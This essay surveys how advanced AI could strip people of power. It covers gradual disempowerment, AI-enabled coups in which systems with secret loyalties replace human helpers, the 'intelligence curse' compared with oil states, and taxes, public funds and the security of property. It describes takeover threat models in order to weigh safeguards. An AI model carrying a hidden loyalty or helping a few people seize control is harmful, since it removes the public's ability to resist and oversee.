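People could lose power without it looking like a disaster. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they might be richer than ever but have less and less say in how the world is run. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

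Everyone could lose power even if machines obeyed their owners. Each company's systems could pursue its profits and together produce a result that none of the owners wanted, much as fishing fleets can empty a sea they all depend on. But the profits would still go to the owners, and the economy would continue to serve them, so the more likely danger is that most people, rather than everyone, would lose power.

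The argument describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a few bottleneck tasks, those people would have plenty of leverage because they could halt the economy. A gradual process also gives people time to react while they can still strike and refuse. Few workers have done so so far, and The New Republic remarks on how quiet they have been about AI, with most of the resistance coming from politicians.

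### Seizing power with few helpers

Power could also change hands quickly. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but the attempt collapsed within days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament building. A coup needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 helpers has about 1 chance in 23,000 of staying secret. If machines replaced all but ten of the helpers, the chance would be about 90%.

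In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain an advantage. The head of a government or company might replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then install, including in the army. Or a few people might have sole access to systems exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

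Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the only evidence is that past coups needed helpers and that machines could replace many of them. The machines would only need to be good enough at the work the plotters couldn't find people willing to do. They could reach that point before they are better than people at everything, while most people still have jobs.

The report's remedies don't rely on anyone's labour. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, outside auditors could search for hidden loyalties, and several branches of government could have access to the most capable systems. A machine that reliably refused to fire on a parliament would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. However, somebody has to decide what counts as an illegal order, and whoever can retrain the machine can train it to stop refusing.

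### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income without relying on their citizens' work. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that rulers who get their income from oil gain little from good schools or fair courts. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same reason to neglect people, and call this the intelligence curse.

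The comparison with oil states has become popular, but writers sometimes overstate it. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, as one of the pairs below shows.

| Countries | Income from resources | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 30% of state revenue in Norway and a third in the Congo | Norway has one of the world's highest standards of living | In the Congo, about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
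| Oman and Equatorial Guinea | Slightly over $8,000 per person a year in each, 1995 to 2014 | In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010 | In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period |

Equatorial Guinea and the Congo fit the theory. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept most of the money, and the state provided little apart from security. But Oman, with about as much resource income per person, treated its people very differently, so a government's source of money doesn't by itself determine how it treats its people. Norway and the Congo are harder to compare. Their governments get similar shares of their revenue from resources, but Norway has far more money per person, and the Congo has suffered long wars.

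Norway probably avoided the resource curse because of its institutions. Before anyone found oil there, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which is also an old democracy, so Norway might be a better guide to the United States' future than Equatorial Guinea.

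The Norwegian state still needs its citizens, despite its oil wealth. If oil supplies 30% of the state's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people who work. They can still strike and vote, and the army still recruits them. Norway's case shows that good institutions can survive a windfall while people keep their leverage, but it is little evidence of whether those institutions would survive if people lost that leverage.

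Oman is a harder case for the safeguards. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog conclude that rulers of oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. That threat gave people in these states leverage even though the government didn't depend on their taxes. Machines that could watch everyone and put down any uprising would remove that leverage too.

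The comparison with oil states may be too mild. Oil states still need human soldiers, officials and drillers, and their rulers know that the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it would probably keep improving. But an economy run by machines might be so rich that supporting everyone would cost its rulers very little.

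### Votes without leverage

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, gives the most obvious answer, that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it delusional to expect democracies to restrain AI companies, because democracies already tolerate great inequalities of wealth and power.

Industrial democracies built pensions, unemployment insurance, public schools and healthcare, but Carvalho argues that they did so to head off socialist revolution. If he is right, voters won these benefits partly because they could also revolt.

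Pensioners are the best evidence that people who don't work can still protect their interests by voting. They can't strike, yet governments treat them generously and hesitate to cut their pensions. But workers support pensions because they expect to retire and because their own parents depend on the payments, so we can't tell how pensioners would fare if nobody in the country worked and the money for pensions came from twenty companies.

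Voting also gives people power only if a government that loses an election has to leave. At present it leaves because officials and soldiers stop obeying it. Machines in those roles could also stop obeying it if they followed the courts and the election result rather than the person in office. So elections could survive the end of human labour, but only if people set the machines up this way in advance.

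People might not use their votes to protect themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that many workers who lost out to technology have supported right-wing populists, whereas the standard theory predicts that they would support left-wing parties and more redistribution. One possible explanation is that they want the standing that work gave them, which a monthly payment doesn't replace.

Most people in the world can't vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are based. If American companies put Kenyan office workers out of work, the Kenyans can't vote for a share of the American tax revenue, and their own government may have little to tax.

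### Taxes on owners and shares for everyone

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how various proposals would affect inequality, first while AI is only a tool, then when it does some essential tasks, and finally when it does them all. Models like this can show which policies would work if governments adopted them, but not whether a government would keep a policy once it no longer needed the people who benefit from it.

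*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The advice is sensible because people have the most leverage now, but taxing early doesn't make the tax harder for a legislature to repeal. Companies could also threaten to move. According to Slashdot, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell favour a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A global tax would leave companies nowhere to move, but it would require agreement between governments that compete over AI.

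Another approach is to give the public part ownership of the companies. Alaska has saved surplus oil revenue in a public fund since 1976, and the fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. Fortune (2026) values the fund at $91 billion. The Nation (2026) describes a much more ambitious plan for AI from Senator Bernie Sanders, under which any AI company that earned over $200 million would have to hand half of its shares to a public fund. Sam Altman has embraced a version of the idea, and Prospect reports that Donald Trump promised in June to talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

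Dividends alone would give people money without power. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* makes the same criticism of a basic income. Sanders's plan would also give the government voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions that hurt the public, according to *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). The LPE Project supports a tax that companies would pay in shares, partly because it would give the public more control over the economy.

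But the government would cast those votes, so the public could control the companies only as far as it could control the government. Legislators can partly protect a fund from political pressure. The Hoover Institution reports that Canada's national pension fund has independently chosen directors and keeps its assets apart from the government's, and that changing its rules requires broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. It adds that such rules reduce political pressure but can't eliminate it.

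Giving shares directly to individuals would avoid relying on a single fund. A government would find it harder to take shares from 200 million people than to change one board's policy. However, people without wages might have to sell their shares to pay for food, and after some years the rich could own them. A ban on selling would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it.

*Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* suggests keeping certain jobs human because of the power they carry. A country could reserve the work of judges, police officers and those who authorise military force for people. This is the only one of these safeguards that restores people's ability to refuse. It might also be the riskiest, because a country with human officers could lose a war to one whose machines decide faster. Countries might therefore keep such a rule only if their rivals did too.

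### Whether societies would let people starve

Noah Smith thinks it is unlikely that a few people will own everything while everyone else dies. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he writes that this scenario is popular in economics classes, but that "in reality, societies seem not to allow this." He expects governments to tax AI owners or limit AI's energy use before it prices people out of food.

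There is a good argument for his view. If the economy grew to 50 times its present size and the population stayed the same, everyone could have today's average income for 2% of total output. The rich wouldn't need to be very kind to agree to this, and many people already give more than 2% of their incomes to strangers. The cost would be higher if land and energy remained scarce, since growth in other parts of the economy wouldn't make food much cheaper.

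The historical record is more mixed than Smith suggests. In most societies that let few people starve, the poor could vote, strike or riot. In his own example, the Indian famine of the late 1800s, the millions who died lived under a colonial government that they couldn't vote out. Rich countries today give well under 1% of their national income in aid to poor people abroad, who can't vote in those countries and have little economic leverage over them.

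Smith can imagine AI owners with robot armies overthrowing governments while most people starve, but he considers this unlikely. He may well be right, but his optimism is based on how societies have behaved so far, and all of those societies needed human soldiers. Avoiding starvation is also a low standard. Smith himself worries about a future in which hairdressers get a 10% raise while a few AI owners become quadrillionaires, and those hairdressers would have very little say in anything.

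### If property is not secure

All of these safeguards, and the argument that comparative advantage will keep people in work, assume that people can keep what they own. Secure property rights alone won't feed people who own nothing, and the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 1% of its wealth. But someone with a field could live off it even if nobody would hire her, and might use a cheap robot to farm it.

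Suppose a company with its own machines can either trade with a town or take the town's land, water and electricity. Let g be what it gains each year from trading, r what the resources would be worth to it, and k the yearly cost of taking and holding them, including any punishment. If taking them ends the trade, the company does better to trade only when

g > r − k

Suppose the company earns $1 million a year from trading with the town, and the town's resources are worth $100 million. If taking them would cost $500 million, because courts would convict the company's managers and soldiers would defend the town, the company trades. If obedient machines have replaced the soldiers and the cost falls to $20 million, the company would gain $80 million by taking the resources, compared with $1 million a year from trading.

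Comparative advantage can guarantee only that g is more than zero. People's safety in this example depends on k, which was high largely because many people would have resisted the theft or refused to take part in it. So when people lose their leverage as soldiers and officials, property becomes less secure, and the labour argument depends on secure property. Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below their old level also fails, because it relies on workers always being able to leave and produce things in the old way, which they couldn't do if someone had taken the land.

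A public fund would be no safer from seizure than land. Its shares would be entries in a register, and citizens would receive profits only as long as the courts upheld their claims and the companies obeyed. Whoever controlled the machines that enforced court rulings could ignore those rulings. Broad ownership therefore protects people much better if control of police and military systems is also widely shared.

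Slashdot reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson finds it implausible that AI could replace all human labour and still obey human property law. His objection applies only if the machines pursue goals of their own instead of doing what their owners want.

Smith's last worry is that AI may successfully demand to own its means of production. His essay assumes that people own AI and receive all its profits. This could change lawfully if a legislature let companies that consist entirely of software hold property, or if an owner with no heirs left his fortune to the system that managed it. Kulveit and colleagues also think that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A government could still tax such a system, but no person would receive the rest of its profits, and its wealth could grow for centuries without being divided among heirs. At present, legislators can prevent this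 by leaving the law as it is.
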